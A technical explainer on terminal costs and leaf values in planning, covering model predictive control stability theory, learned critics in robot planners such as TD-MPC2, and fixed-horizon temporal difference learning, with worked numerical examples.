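If the leaf values are the exact values of some policy, as they would be with unlimited rollouts, the planner is guaranteed to do at least as well as that policy from every state, however far the policy's values are from V*. In the example, always taking A is worth exactly 2, and a planner that uses 2 as its leaf value switches to B and earns 5.

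### How much look-ahead random rollouts need

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much search is needed when the leaf values come from random play. Their algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, runs m random rollouts after each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With A actions per state, they define the effective horizon as

H = k + log_A(m)

using the k and m that make this smallest while still giving at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If a problem has 3 actions and needs 3 steps of search with 9 rollouts per sequence, H is 3 + 2 = 5.

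H is a property of the problem, so it can differ greatly from a planner's own effective horizon. Suppose every correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end of an episode of T steps. A planner with zero leaf values must search all T steps. But H is small, because a correct first action slightly raises the average final score even if the agent then plays randomly. If only one sequence of actions earns any points, random play almost never finds it, so H is about T.

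For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, played with three actions, H is at most 10.2. The corresponding bound on the steps needed for learning is about 180 million, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10^25. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the same comparison across their 155 environments. For PPO, the worst-case bound was typically wrong by a factor of 72 billion. A bound based on how far ahead a planner must look if it ignores all later rewards, which amounts to using zero leaf values, was typically wrong by a factor of 110,000, and the bound based on H by a factor of 31. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where it was optimal to choose the action that does best when followed by random play, but in only 15 of the other 51.

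## Terminal costs in model predictive control

The standard bound on a planner's loss divides by 1 − γ, so it gives no guarantee when the planner doesn't discount (γ = 1). Classical model predictive control usually doesn't discount, because later performance matters as much as present performance. A chemical reactor, for example, must still be at the right temperature next month. The first requirement is stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen target state and stays close to it if it starts close. A poor leaf value can make a controller unstable even when its model is perfect.

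At every step, the controller plans N inputs and applies only the first. N is the search depth, which control engineers call the prediction horizon. Each step of a plan has a stage cost, which usually grows with the distance from the target, and the plan's total cost is the sum of its stage costs plus a terminal cost. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces the idea to 1963, but it had little impact until engineers began using it in chemical plants in the 1970s.

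Many controllers also have a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end inside a chosen set of states, the terminal region. The constraint ensures that the controller can keep finding acceptable plans, a guarantee engineers call recursive feasibility. Without it, a plan could end with a car at full speed one metre from a wall. That plan may break no rule within the horizon, yet one step later there may be no acceptable plan left.

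### A system that doubles at every step

Take a system whose state x is a single number, with a target of 0. Left alone, the state doubles at every step, and the controller can add an input u:

next state = 2x + u,  stage cost = x² + u²

Suppose the terminal cost is p·x². A one-step controller then chooses u to minimise x² + u² + p·(2x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −2p·x/(1 + p), which takes the state to 2x/(1 + p). The total is (1 + 4p/(1 + p))·x², which is again a number times x². The cost of longer plans therefore follows from a simple rule, known as the Riccati recursion:

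new p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p)

With no terminal cost, p starts at 0 and the recursion gives 1, 3, 4, 4.2, 4.231 and so on, approaching 2 + √5. The lowest possible cost over an endless future is therefore about 4.236x². An N-step controller chooses its first input using the value of p after N − 1 rounds of the recursion, because N − 1 steps of the plan remain after that input.

| N | p after the first step | Input | Next state | Actual total cost | Excess over the optimum |
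|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2x | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | −x | x | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4.333x² | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 4.238x² | 0.05% |
| endless | 4.236 | −1.618x | 0.382x | 4.236x² | 0 |

At N = 1 the controller does nothing, because an input adds to the cost immediately and its benefit comes after the cutoff. The state therefore doubles at every step. At N = 2 the controller plans to hold the state at x for one step and then apply no input, for a total cost of 3x². But it makes the same plan again at the next step, so it incurs a cost of 2x² at every step and never gets closer to the target. At N = 3 it halves the state at every step.

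A terminal cost of (2 + √5)·x² is an exact leaf value, so it gives the optimal controller with a horizon of only one step (N = 1). A terminal cost of 3x² is not exact, but it makes a one-step controller behave the same as the three-step controller with no terminal cost.

### The stability condition

The terminal cost doesn't have to be exact. Write F for the terminal cost and ℓ for the stage cost. The usual condition is that from every state x in the terminal region, some admissible input u keeps the next state in the region and satisfies

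F(next state) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u)

The terminal cost must be able to fall by at least the stage cost. Grüne describes *Constrained model predictive control*, a 2000 survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, as probably the first systematic account of the conditions needed for the stability proof.

The proof compares two consecutive plans. Let V(x) be the cost of the best N-step plan from x, including its terminal cost. After applying the first input, the controller could keep the remaining N − 1 inputs and append one that satisfies the condition. This new plan drops the first stage cost and adds one at the end, where the terminal cost falls by at least as much as the added stage cost. The new plan therefore costs at most V(x) minus the first stage cost, and the best plan from the next state can't cost more than that.

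V therefore falls at every step until the system reaches the target, so V is a Lyapunov function. Since V can't go below zero, the stage costs can add up to at most its starting value. They must then shrink towards zero, and the state must approach the target. The extended plan is always available, which also proves recursive feasibility.

In the doubling system, a terminal cost of p·x² satisfies the condition when 1 + 4p/(1 + p) ≤ p, or equivalently when p ≥ 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24. With p = 10, more than twice the exact value of 2 + √5, a one-step controller starting at x = 1 chooses u = −1.82 and incurs a stage cost of 4.31. V falls by 4.48, from 4.64 to 0.15, which is more than the stage cost, so the guarantee holds. The total cost is 5.1% above the optimum with this one-step horizon and 0.1% above it with N = 2.

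Under this condition, F may overestimate the remaining cost but not underestimate it. If an input satisfies the condition at every step, the successive drops in F add up to at least the sum of all future stage costs, so F must be at least as large as the optimal cost. If the terminal cost is too low, the controller can delay control action that is needed now. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, since in this example any p above 1 stabilises the system at N = 1.

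Grüne points out that a terminal cost can make V much larger than the optimal cost, so the performance bound is weak at short horizons. As the horizon N grows, V approaches the optimal cost and the controller's performance becomes nearly optimal.

### Quasi-infinite horizon control

The simplest way to meet the condition is to require every plan to end exactly at the target. The terminal cost can then be zero, because staying at the target costs nothing. But this requirement can rule out many starting states. If the input in the doubling system must lie between −1 and 1, a state starting at x = 0.9 can get no lower than 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 in three steps, so no three-step plan ends at 0.

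A terminal region around the target makes this easier. The optimal infinite-horizon input, −1.618x, stays within the limits when x is between −0.618 and 0.618, and it moves the state closer to 0. That interval can therefore serve as the terminal region, with 4.236x² as the terminal cost. From x = 0.9, the plan enters this region after two steps.

*A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability* (Chen and Allgöwer, 1998) extends this construction to nonlinear systems. The engineer first approximates the system near the target with a linear one and designs a simple feedback rule for it, then solves a matrix equation to get a quadratic terminal cost. Finally, the engineer looks for a region around the target where the rule respects the input limits and the neglected nonlinear terms are too small to break the stability guarantee.

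Inside this region, the terminal cost is an upper bound on the cost of following the simple rule forever. A plan with a finite number of steps therefore accounts for an endless future, hence the name "quasi-infinite". The controller replans at every step, even inside the region, and never applies the simple rule. The rule serves only to prove that an acceptable continuation exists.

Chen and Allgöwer tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables and a limited input. With the terminal cost and region, a horizon of 1.5 time units was enough. Without them, the system was unstable at 1.5, and trial and error gave 3.5 as the shortest horizon that worked. They ran three controllers from six starting states on the same software:

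| Terminal condition | Horizon | Computing time | Starting states with an acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal cost and region | 1.5 | 570–859 s | 6 of 6 |
| None | 3.5 | 1,492–1,724 s | 6 of 6 |
| Plan must end at the target | 3.5 | 5,093–5,729 s | 2 of 6 |

In the cases Chen and Allgöwer compared, the three controllers steered the system about equally well, so the main gain was faster computation. They admit the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the controller with no terminal condition, because engineers have ways to speed it up.

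The guarantee holds even if the optimiser runs out of time before finding the best plan, because the controller can fall back on the old plan with one extra input at the end. The proof assumes a perfect model, no disturbances and complete measurements of the state.

Finding a large enough terminal region can be difficult. In the test system, the first method Chen and Allgöwer tried gave a very small region, while a less conservative check allowed one about five times as wide. The region shrank as they made the system more nonlinear.

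### Stability without a terminal cost

A terminal cost of zero can't satisfy the stability condition away from the target, because F has no room to fall. Yet the doubling system is stable with no terminal cost from N = 3 onwards. Grüne (2012), in *NMPC without terminal constraints*, surveys results that explain why, many of them from his own work with co-authors. They replace the full drop in V with a partial one:

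V(next state) ≤ V(x) − α·ℓ(x, u)

Here α is a number above 0 and at most 1. V still falls at every step, so the system is stable, and the total cost is at most the optimum divided by α. In the doubling system at N = 1, V is x² and quadruples at the next step. At N = 2, V stays constant, so α would be 0. At N = 3, V falls from 4x² to x², a drop of 3x² against a stage cost of 3.25x², so α is 12/13. This guarantees a total cost within 8.3% of the optimum, and the actual excess is 2.3%.

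Engineers can rarely compute V for every state, so the theory is based on simpler assumptions. The stage cost grows with the distance from the target, and every allowed state has an input that leads to another allowed state. There is also a single number B such that, from every state and for every N, the best N-step plan costs at most B times the lowest possible stage cost in that state.

If the first stage cost of a plan is ℓ₀, the whole plan costs at most B·ℓ₀, so at least one of its N stage costs is at most B·ℓ₀/N. A long plan must therefore pass close to the target at some point. On the next turn, the controller can follow the old plan to that point and switch to the best plan from there. The switch adds at most (B − 1)·B·ℓ₀/N to the cost, which gives α ≥ 1 − B(B − 1)/N. In the doubling system, where B is 4.236, this guarantees stability for N ≥ 14.

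A more careful argument gives

α = 1 − (B − 1)^N / (B^(N−1) − (B − 1)^(N−1))

which is positive when

N > 2 + ln(B − 1) / (ln B − ln(B − 1))

For the doubling system, this guarantees stability from N = 7. The guaranteed total cost is at most 5.1 times the optimum at N = 7, 1.46 times at N = 10 and 1.02 times at N = 20. The real controller does far better than these guarantees, but Grüne notes that B alone cannot guarantee stability at a shorter horizon, because some system with the same B would be unstable. Using a separate B for each plan length lowers the horizon required for the doubling system to N = 6.

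The required horizon grows quickly with B, from 23 steps for B = 10 to 460 for B = 100. As N increases, α approaches 1. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizons* (2012) proves that controllers that may apply several inputs before replanning also come as close as desired to the best possible performance if the horizon is long enough. According to Grüne, applying the first half of each plan makes the required horizon grow only in proportion to B, although the controller then reacts to new measurements less often.

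The assumption about B excludes the situations in which zero leaf values did most harm earlier. Under it, a low cost now implies a low total cost later, so costs can't stay low for 20 steps and then become ruinous. In the doubling system, the distance from the target adds to the cost at every step, whereas in the choice between a reward of 1 now and 10 later, the early steps did not indicate the larger reward.

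Engineers can sometimes reduce B by changing the stage cost. If the stage cost in the doubling system penalizes effort by 0.1u² instead of u², B falls to 1.37 and the theory guarantees stability at N = 2. But the controller then uses too much energy for applications where energy use matters.

One of Grüne's examples has 64 simulated agents moving across a plane towards a target. The controller plans six steps of 0.02 seconds each, and an agent at top speed covers only 0.12 units over those six steps. After 1,000 steps the target moves three units away, behind three obstacles. The agents still avoid each other and get past the obstacles to the new target. The controller multiplies the last stage cost by 20, which acts as a crude leaf value, but it has no terminal constraint or specially designed terminal cost.

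Some stage costs don't measure distance from a target. In another example, Grüne uses the doubling system with a stage cost of u² alone and requires the state to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. With no terminal cost, a five-step plan lets the state drift to the edge of this range by the end, because the plan ignores any later costs. But the controller replans before the state gets there, so the actual state stays near 0. As N grows, the average cost approaches the optimum exponentially fast. Replanning corrects the error caused by the cutoff here, which it couldn't do for the trapped bishop in chess. The proof requires that long optimal plans pass close to the best resting state, even if they leave it again near the end.

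### Choosing between the two approaches

A terminal cost and region suit systems that engineers understand well near the target, especially if the controller has little time to compute. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) calls the horizon length the dominant factor in computation, so a terminal cost that shortens the horizon can be worth a lot of design work. A terminal cost and region also make the guarantee easier to establish for many systems, since B is usually hard to calculate. Schulze Darup and Cannon show in *A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* that engineers can use a terminal region and cost to calculate how long the horizon must be if the controller uses neither.

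Leaving out terminal conditions makes sense when a suitable region is hard to build or would exclude too many starting states. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) omits them partly because a terminal constraint generally reduces the set of states from which the controller works, unless the horizon is long. For example, in the doubling system with limited input, no three-step plan from x = 0.9 can end at 0, but the three-step controller with no terminal condition moves the state to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, and keeps halving it. A terminal condition for Grüne's swarm would have required either a terminal region that contained the obstacles or a much longer horizon.

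Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, propose a compromise in which the controller plans N steps and then M more, and multiplies the stage costs of the last M steps by a weight of at least 1/α, where α is the value for an M-step controller with no terminal cost. The weighted cost of the last M steps then acts as a terminal cost that satisfies the stability condition near the target. In the doubling system with M = 3, the unweighted cost of those steps is 4x², just below the required 4.236x². Multiplying it by 13/12 gives 4.333x², which is enough.

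In their example, which has two state variables, a controller with no terminal cost is stable only if its horizon is at least six steps, where α is 0.76. They use N = 10 and M = 6 with weights from 1.31 to 10,000. Larger weights enlarge the set of starting states with guaranteed stability, up to a limit set by how far the controller can steer the system in N steps. But the performance bound is the weight times the optimal cost, so at a weight of 10,000 it is almost uninformative.

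Some systems don't allow a terminal region. Hamze and colleagues point out that on a motorway, other vehicles can enter or leave the area around a truck after the plan ends, so no region is certain to remain safe. With zero terminal cost, they recorded collisions in 86% of episodes at N = 1 and in none at N = 2, but driving costs remained high, and they turned to a terminal cost learned from simulated driving.

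## Learned terminal values in robots and simulated control

Engineers can rarely derive a terminal cost by hand for a walking robot or a truck in traffic. The controller also has a fraction of a second to choose each action, so it can simulate only a few steps. Many recent planners therefore use a learned critic as the terminal value. These critics usually have no stability guarantee, so the evidence for them comes from experiments that run the same planner with and without the critic.

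### One decision in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang introduced in 2023, learns to control simulated robots by trial and error. According to Lin and colleagues, who built their own method on it, an encoder converts the robot's observations into a latent state, a list of numbers like MuZero's hidden state. Given a latent state and an action, a second network predicts the next latent state and a third predicts the reward. A critic estimates the value of taking an action in a latent state, and a policy network proposes actions without planning.

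With the default settings, the planner starts each decision by sampling 512 sequences of three actions. The policy network supplies 24 of them, and the rest come from a normal distribution centred on the previous plan. The model predicts the rewards and latent states along each sequence. At the end of the sequence, the policy network supplies one more action, and the critic's value for that action is the leaf value. The planner keeps the 64 sequences with the highest scores and refits the normal distribution to them, giving better sequences more weight. It repeats this for six rounds, carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and plans again from the next state.

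Suppose γ is 0.99 and the planner has kept only two sequences. Sequence A earns 0.9 on each of three simulated steps and ends at a leaf worth 60, so it scores 2.67 + 0.970 × 60 = 60.89. Sequence B earns 0.5 per step and ends at a leaf worth 63, so it scores 1.49 + 0.970 × 63 = 62.61. TD-MPC2 halves the difference in scores and exponentiates it, which gives A a weight of e^(−0.86) = 0.42 relative to B. If A's first action was 0.2 and B's was 0.8, the new average first action is (0.42 × 0.2 + 0.8)/1.42 = 0.62. If both leaf values were zero, A would score higher and the average would be 0.41.

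TD-MPC2 sets its discount factor, γ, to 1 − 5/T for episodes of T decisions, within limits of 0.95 and 0.995. Between those limits, the usual measure of planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a fifth of an episode. For 500 decisions, γ is 0.99 and the horizon is 100 decisions, compared with a search depth of 3. The three simulated steps hold only 3% of the total discount weight, and the critic must account for the other 97%. The critic learns from one-step bootstrapped targets, which don't limit its horizon. With an accurate critic, TD-MPC2 would give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 10 as late as the 230th decision, but with zero leaf values, the 10 would have to arrive by the third.

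### Planning with and without a critic

Some early planners with learned models had no critic. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned a model from camera images and chose among 12-step action sequences by their predicted rewards alone. Their 2019 successor, Dreamer, used the same kind of model but added a critic. It trains a policy network on imagined 15-step sequences, with the critic's value at the end of each, and then acts without searching. Dreamer averaged 823 points out of 1,000 across 20 simulated control tasks, compared with 332 for PlaNet.

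Unlike PlaNet, Dreamer has both a critic and a policy network. To separate their effects, Hafner and colleagues also trained a policy network without a critic, and they varied the number of imagined steps. Dreamer's performance depended least on that number, and it did well even with short sequences. With 20 imagined steps, Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

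POLO, a 2018 method by Kendall Lowrey and colleagues, kept the search and added a critic at the leaves, but it used an exact simulator as its model. It also had to run the planner for every state it used to train the critic, which took a lot of computation. Sikchi and colleagues designed LOOP to avoid this by training the critic with a separate policy network and planning only when the robot acts. They report that LOOP needed much less experience to learn with look-ahead than without it. Both versions had a critic, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the critic helped the search.

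More recent experiments have tested the critic's contribution directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions*, Li and Lee (2026) simulated a chemical reactor whose product breaks down after it forms. The controller had to keep the product's concentration at a changing target despite random disturbances. It planned three steps (54 seconds) ahead, and its discount factor of γ = 0.98 gives a scale of 15 minutes.

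One version of the planner used a terminal cost of zero. The other used a critic fitted to the costs that followed each state in simulated runs, with five to eight rounds of new runs and refitting. Both versions used the same model, step costs and constraints. The critic reduced the squared tracking error by 77% to 86% across five random seeds. With the first seed, the error fell from 3.20 to 0.46.

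The controller without a critic often settled some distance from the target, probably because changing the input is penalized immediately, while much of the benefit comes after the third step. Li and Lee trained, selected and scored their controllers on the same disturbance sequences, so the improvement could be smaller under new disturbances.

*TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) plans for a robot arm that must push past obstacles with its whole length. The planner looks 8 steps ahead, or 0.2 seconds, and uses a critic trained on recorded demonstrations. In a maze of cylinders, the arm succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with the critic and 2 of 10 without it. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the critic made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 8% of the time. Even without the critic, the planner had some guidance, since it penalized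 distance from the goal at each simulated step. That penalty can mislead it in a maze, where the arm may first have to move away from the goal to get round a cylinder.

Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2026), in *Soft MPCritic*, varied search depth as well. Their simulated drone had to fly laps inside a ring-shaped zone, avoid four obstacles and keep its tilt and speed within limits. A 20-step planner without a critic couldn't do this reliably, even with an exact model. Adding a critic, with the same number of sampled plans, let the drone fly laps reliably after 200,000 training steps, even though the planner's model also had to be learned. Shortening the search to five steps slowed learning, but the drone still reached high performance after 2 million training steps. Searching beyond 20 steps without a critic can also help, but it requires more sampled plans.

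### Mixed results with trucks

A learned terminal cost gave less consistent results in the truck simulations of Hamze and colleagues. Their critic learned from the controller's step costs with a discount factor of γ = 0.98, which gives an effective horizon of 50 steps, or 10 seconds. The controller planned at most five steps, or one second, ahead. Hamze and colleagues also tried rollouts of 10 or 20 steps in which all vehicles followed a simple driving rule.

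The table shows the average cost per step over 100 episodes with noisy sensors, followed by the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

| Steps planned | Zero terminal cost | 10-step rollout | 20-step rollout | Learned terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234,519 (86%) | 65,159 (39%) | 65,150 (43%) | 1,475 (0%) |
| 2 | 1,769 (0%) | 1,072 (0%) | 5,851 (3%) | 585 (0%) |
| 3 | 830 (0%) | 3,261 (1%) | 6,395 (4%) | 329 (0%) |
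| 4 | 1,259 (0%) | 3,978 (2%) | 5,129 (4%) | 979 (0%) |
| 5 | 754 (0%) | 2,499 (1%) | 2,390 (2%) | 1,872 (1%) |

When the controller plans one step ahead with no terminal cost, the truck keeps its speed behind a slower vehicle until it is too late to brake. The learned terminal cost prevents this because it is high when the truck is close to a slow vehicle. When planning five steps ahead, however, the controller did worse with the learned cost than with no terminal cost.

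Costs varied widely between episodes, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The learned cost's advantage is about 3.5 standard errors at two steps and 2.0 at three, while its disadvantage at five is only 1.3. But in a separate test with exact sensor readings, it again did worse at five steps (2,178 against 448) and also did worse at three (1,015 against 647). The benefit is therefore clear only for the shortest searches.

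Hamze and colleagues don't explain the result at five steps. Poor traffic prediction is probably not the main cause, because predicted positions were typically off by only about 0.1 metres after five steps. Another possibility is that a deeper search reaches more leaves and so is more likely to find one whose cost the critic underestimates.

Extending the rollouts from 10 to 20 steps also raised the collision rate at every search depth. The rollouts assume that surrounding vehicles never change lanes, so the simulated traffic is safer than the traffic the truck meets. A longer rollout covers more of the future but relies on this wrong assumption for longer.

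Planning was slower with the learned terminal cost because the network has to score every leaf the search can reach. Planning three steps ahead with it took 92 milliseconds per decision, compared with 18 for five steps with zero terminal cost. Hamze and colleagues didn't test whether zero terminal cost with more than five steps would have done as well in the same time.

The critic also needed careful tuning. At γ = 0.995, it learned to avoid collisions by slowing the truck almost to a standstill. Training was unstable at 0.90 and 0.95. Training the critic with a different speed weight from the controller's made the combined controller drive worse, because the leaf values were no longer on the same scale as the simulated costs.

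### Why the critic overestimates

A planner chooses the sequence with the highest score, so it tends to choose leaves that the critic overestimates. In TD-MPC2, a small error can change which sequence it chooses. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, leaf values can be as high as 100, while the total discounted simulated rewards of two three-step sequences can differ by at most 2.97. Overestimating one leaf by 3.1 can therefore outweigh any difference in simulated rewards.

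Experience should correct such errors, because training lowers the estimate when the robot goes to an overrated state and receives less reward than the critic predicted. Lin and colleagues argue that this correction often fails in TD-MPC2 because the critic evaluates one policy while another controls the robot. Sikchi and colleagues had described the same problem in LOOP and called it "actor divergence".

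TD-MPC2's critic estimates the value of following the policy network. The critic's training target is the reward plus γ times its own estimate for the policy network's next action. TD-MPC2 trains the policy network to choose actions the critic rates highly, so overestimated values enter the targets and the errors spread to earlier states. But the planner controls the robot, and if its three simulated steps show that an overrated action goes badly, it chooses another. The robot then never gathers the experience that would correct the critic.

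Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of six states, two of which end the episode. Starting from the left, a one-step planner finds a reward of 10 and takes it, so it never visits the other end state, whose value the critic overestimates. When the planner later starts from the right, the uncorrected value leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed the critic alone would have visited the overestimated state early and corrected the error.

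They measured the overestimate by comparing the critic's estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone. The overestimate was larger in robots with more control inputs. It was 15% for the one-legged robot, which has 4 inputs, and 231% for a trotting dog with 36. For the humanoid, which has 61, it was 2,159% when running and 746% in a second task. The planner's leaf errors may be smaller than these, because the ideal leaf value is V*, which is at least as high as the policy network's true value.

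TD-MPC2 still performs well in some tasks despite these overestimates. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a theoretical result that look-ahead reduces the effect of leaf errors to at most γ^(D−1) times what it would be if actions were chosen greedily from the critic. But with γ = 0.99 and D = 3, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%. A more likely reason is that much of the overestimate is the same at every leaf, and that part doesn't affect how plans rank.

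### Keeping the critic and planner consistent

TD-M(PC)², the method that Lin and colleagues propose, changes how the policy network learns. The network now maximizes

Q(s, a) − α·log π(a|s) + β·log μ(a|s)

The first term is the critic's value for action a in state s. The second encourages the policy π to keep its actions varied. The third, which is new, uses the planner's recorded action probabilities μ to penalize actions it was unlikely to take.

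Suppose the critic gives one action a value of 50 and another 45, but log μ is −10 for the first and −1 for the second. With β = 1 and the second term left out, the first action scores 40 and the second action scores 44. The policy network therefore learns to prefer the second action, which the robot has probably tried. The critic's targets then include fewer actions unfamiliar to the robot.

The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no additional computation. Lin and colleagues tested it on 14 humanoid movement tasks with five random seeds each. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return, excluding one task with a different reward scale. On seven other tasks with dogs and simpler humanoids, the average improvement was slight and came mainly from the dog tasks. Overestimation fell sharply in all four tasks where they had measured it.

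In two tasks, they also tried a policy network that only imitated the planner's past actions, without using the critic, and it did nearly as well as the full method. A critic can therefore supply useful leaf values even if it evaluates a copy of the planner's earlier behaviour. This fits the result that a planner with an exact model, using a policy's exact values at the leaves, does at least as well as that policy.

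LOOP restricts the planner instead. It draws its first action sequences partly from the policy network and refits them for only a few rounds, which keeps the final plan close to what the network would do. Lin and colleagues leave the planner unrestricted because, they argue, this approach limits exploration.

Banker and colleagues compute the critic's targets with the same planner that controls the drone, so the critic learns the value of the planner's behavior. This requires planning for every training state, which LOOP was designed to avoid. To reduce the computation, they store each state's plan and improve it slightly whenever the critic trains on that state again. The planner then needs only about a tenth as many sampled plans for training as for control. In a pendulum task, training ran at 124 steps per second on a laptop, compared with 40 when each target took five rounds of planning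 from scratch.

Li and Lee make the planner avoid leaves where the critic is uncertain. Their critic returns a predicted cost μ and an uncertainty σ, and the terminal cost is μ + κσ. With κ = 3, a leaf with a predicted cost of 10 costs 11.5 if its uncertainty is 0.5 and 22 if its uncertainty is 4. They followed the tracking error through successive rounds of training until it first rose. With κ = 3, it had by then fallen to an average of 19% of its level without a critic, compared with 54% for κ = 0 and 71% for κ = −3, which favours uncertain leaves. Runs with κ = 0 sometimes reached a lower error than those with κ = 3, but improved less steadily.

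### Which tasks need a terminal value

Leaving out the terminal value does little harm if the rewards within the search distinguish good plans from bad ones. Hamze and colleagues penalized a truck more as it got closer to the vehicle in front, and planning two steps ahead was enough to prevent collisions. Tasks that reward a robot for running speed at every step also give quick feedback, because a stumble soon lowers the reward. This resembles the condition for stability without a terminal cost, that a low cost now implies a low total cost later.

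The losses are larger when a good plan looks no better, or even worse, than the alternatives until after the cutoff, as with input changes in the reactor. The drone can gain speed throughout its 20 simulated steps and end up unable to avoid the next obstacle. None of these experiments varied only the delay of the reward, so the evidence for this pattern comes from comparing different machines, planners and critics.

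If the only reward comes when the task is complete, a short search with zero leaf values rarely reaches it. A critic can help only after training has included some successes. MuZero probably had none in Montezuma's Revenge, while human demonstrations provided them for TACTIC's critic.

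## Critics trained to look only a fixed number of steps ahead

Most critics in these robot and drone planners estimate all later rewards. A fixed-horizon critic instead predicts the rewards over exactly the next h steps. De Asis, Chan and colleagues developed ways to train such critics in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They mainly wanted to make learning stable, and their agents didn't search. But a planner that used one of these critics at its leaves would count no rewards more than h steps past a leaf.

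### One value function for each horizon

The method trains a series of value functions, V^1 to V^H, where V^h predicts the discounted rewards of the next h steps. If a step gives a reward r and leads to state s′, the target for V^h is

target = r + γ · V^(h−1)(s′)

and V^0 is 0 in every state. Richard Sutton had described the procedure in 1988 but didn't test it, because computation and storage grow in proportion to H.

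One example is a chain of four states, s₁ to s₄, with one action in each. The actions give rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 10, in order, and the last one ends the episode. In this example, γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each update replaces the old estimate with its target.

In the first episode, all three estimates for s₄ become 10 and all three for s₁ become 1. In the second, V^2(s₃) becomes 0.9 × V^1(s₄) = 9, and so does V^3(s₃), but V^1(s₃) stays at 0 because its target is only the immediate reward. In the third, V^3(s₂) becomes 0.9 × V^2(s₃) = 8.1. In the fourth, the target for V^3(s₁) is 1 + 0.9 × V^2(s₂) = 1, so that estimate stays at 1. Further episodes don't change any of the estimates.

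| State | Steps to the reward of 10 | V^1 | V^2 | V^3 | Ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.29 |
| s₂ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| s₃ | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| s₄ | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

V^3(s₁) depends on V^2(s₂), which depends on V^1(s₃), which depends only on the reward for leaving s₃. Each step lowers the horizon by one, so after h steps the targets reach V^0, which is always 0. A reward h + 1 steps away therefore never enters V^h, however long training lasts. MuZero's ten-step targets aren't limited in this way, because they end in an estimate of all later rewards.

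The differences between values at neighbouring horizons show when rewards arrive. In the table, V^2(s₃) − V^1(s₃) = 9 is the discounted reward from the second step alone. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, use fixed-horizon learning to explain an agent's choices. They predict what will happen at each future step after the chosen action and after an alternative, so that a person can compare the two.

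### Why this prevents divergence

Ordinary bootstrapping can make a critic's estimates grow without limit when the critic is an approximation, so that updating its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, and the training data come from a different policy than the one it evaluates. Researchers call the combination of these three conditions the "deadly triad".

Suppose a critic has a single weight w and gives one state a value of w and the next a value of 2w. The reward is 0 and γ is 0.99, so the correct weight is 0. If the data contain only the move from the first state to the second, the target for w is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. Each update towards the target raises w, which raises the target almost twice as much. With fixed horizons, each value function has its own weight, and the target for w_h is 1.98 × w_(h−1). Since w₀ is 0, w₁ shrinks to 0. The target for w₂ then approaches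 0, and the same happens for each later weight in turn.

De Asis and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem with zero rewards that is known for making ordinary bootstrapping diverge. They used a discount of γ = 0.99 and a horizon of H = 100, and ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 steps. The weights of the 100th value function were unstable at first, because all horizons started with the same weights and the early updates resembled ordinary bootstrapping. After that, the weights consistently converged to a solution that gave the correct value of 0 in every state.

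The stability argument assumes that horizons don't share weights, but De Asis and colleagues also built a deep version in which 64 horizons share the hidden layers of one neural network. They compared it with DQN, a standard deep form of Q-learning, on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. They ran each method 30 times for 500,000 frames, or roughly 1,000 episodes per run. Neither method used a target network, the temporarily frozen copy that DQN normally uses to keep its targets steady.

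The fixed-horizon version improved more steadily than DQN, varied much less between runs and had a higher average return over training. It was also much less sensitive to γ, whereas DQN diverged immediately with γ = 1. Adding a target network helped DQN only slightly.

At γ = 0.99, the steps after the 64th hold 53% of the total discount weight, and the better agent ignored them. This probably did little harm because LunarLander rewards progress towards the landing pad throughout the episode. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stability. De Asis and colleagues point out that learning to predict 64 related quantities may have given the network more useful internal features.

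### Computation, policies and cutoff error

One-step learning updates H value functions for every real step. With n real rewards in each target, V^h can bootstrap from V^(h−n), so the method needs only H/n value functions. The total is n − 1 + H/n operations per step, which reaches its minimum of 2√H − 1 at n = √H. For H = 64, that is 15 operations instead of 64.

This saving applies only when the critic evaluates a fixed policy. To learn the best achievable rewards, the critic needs to know the best action, which depends on how many steps remain. With one step left, an agent should take a reward of 1, but with five left it may do better to walk towards a reward of 10. Each horizon therefore has its own greedy policy, and a method that skips horizons doesn't learn the best actions for those it skips.

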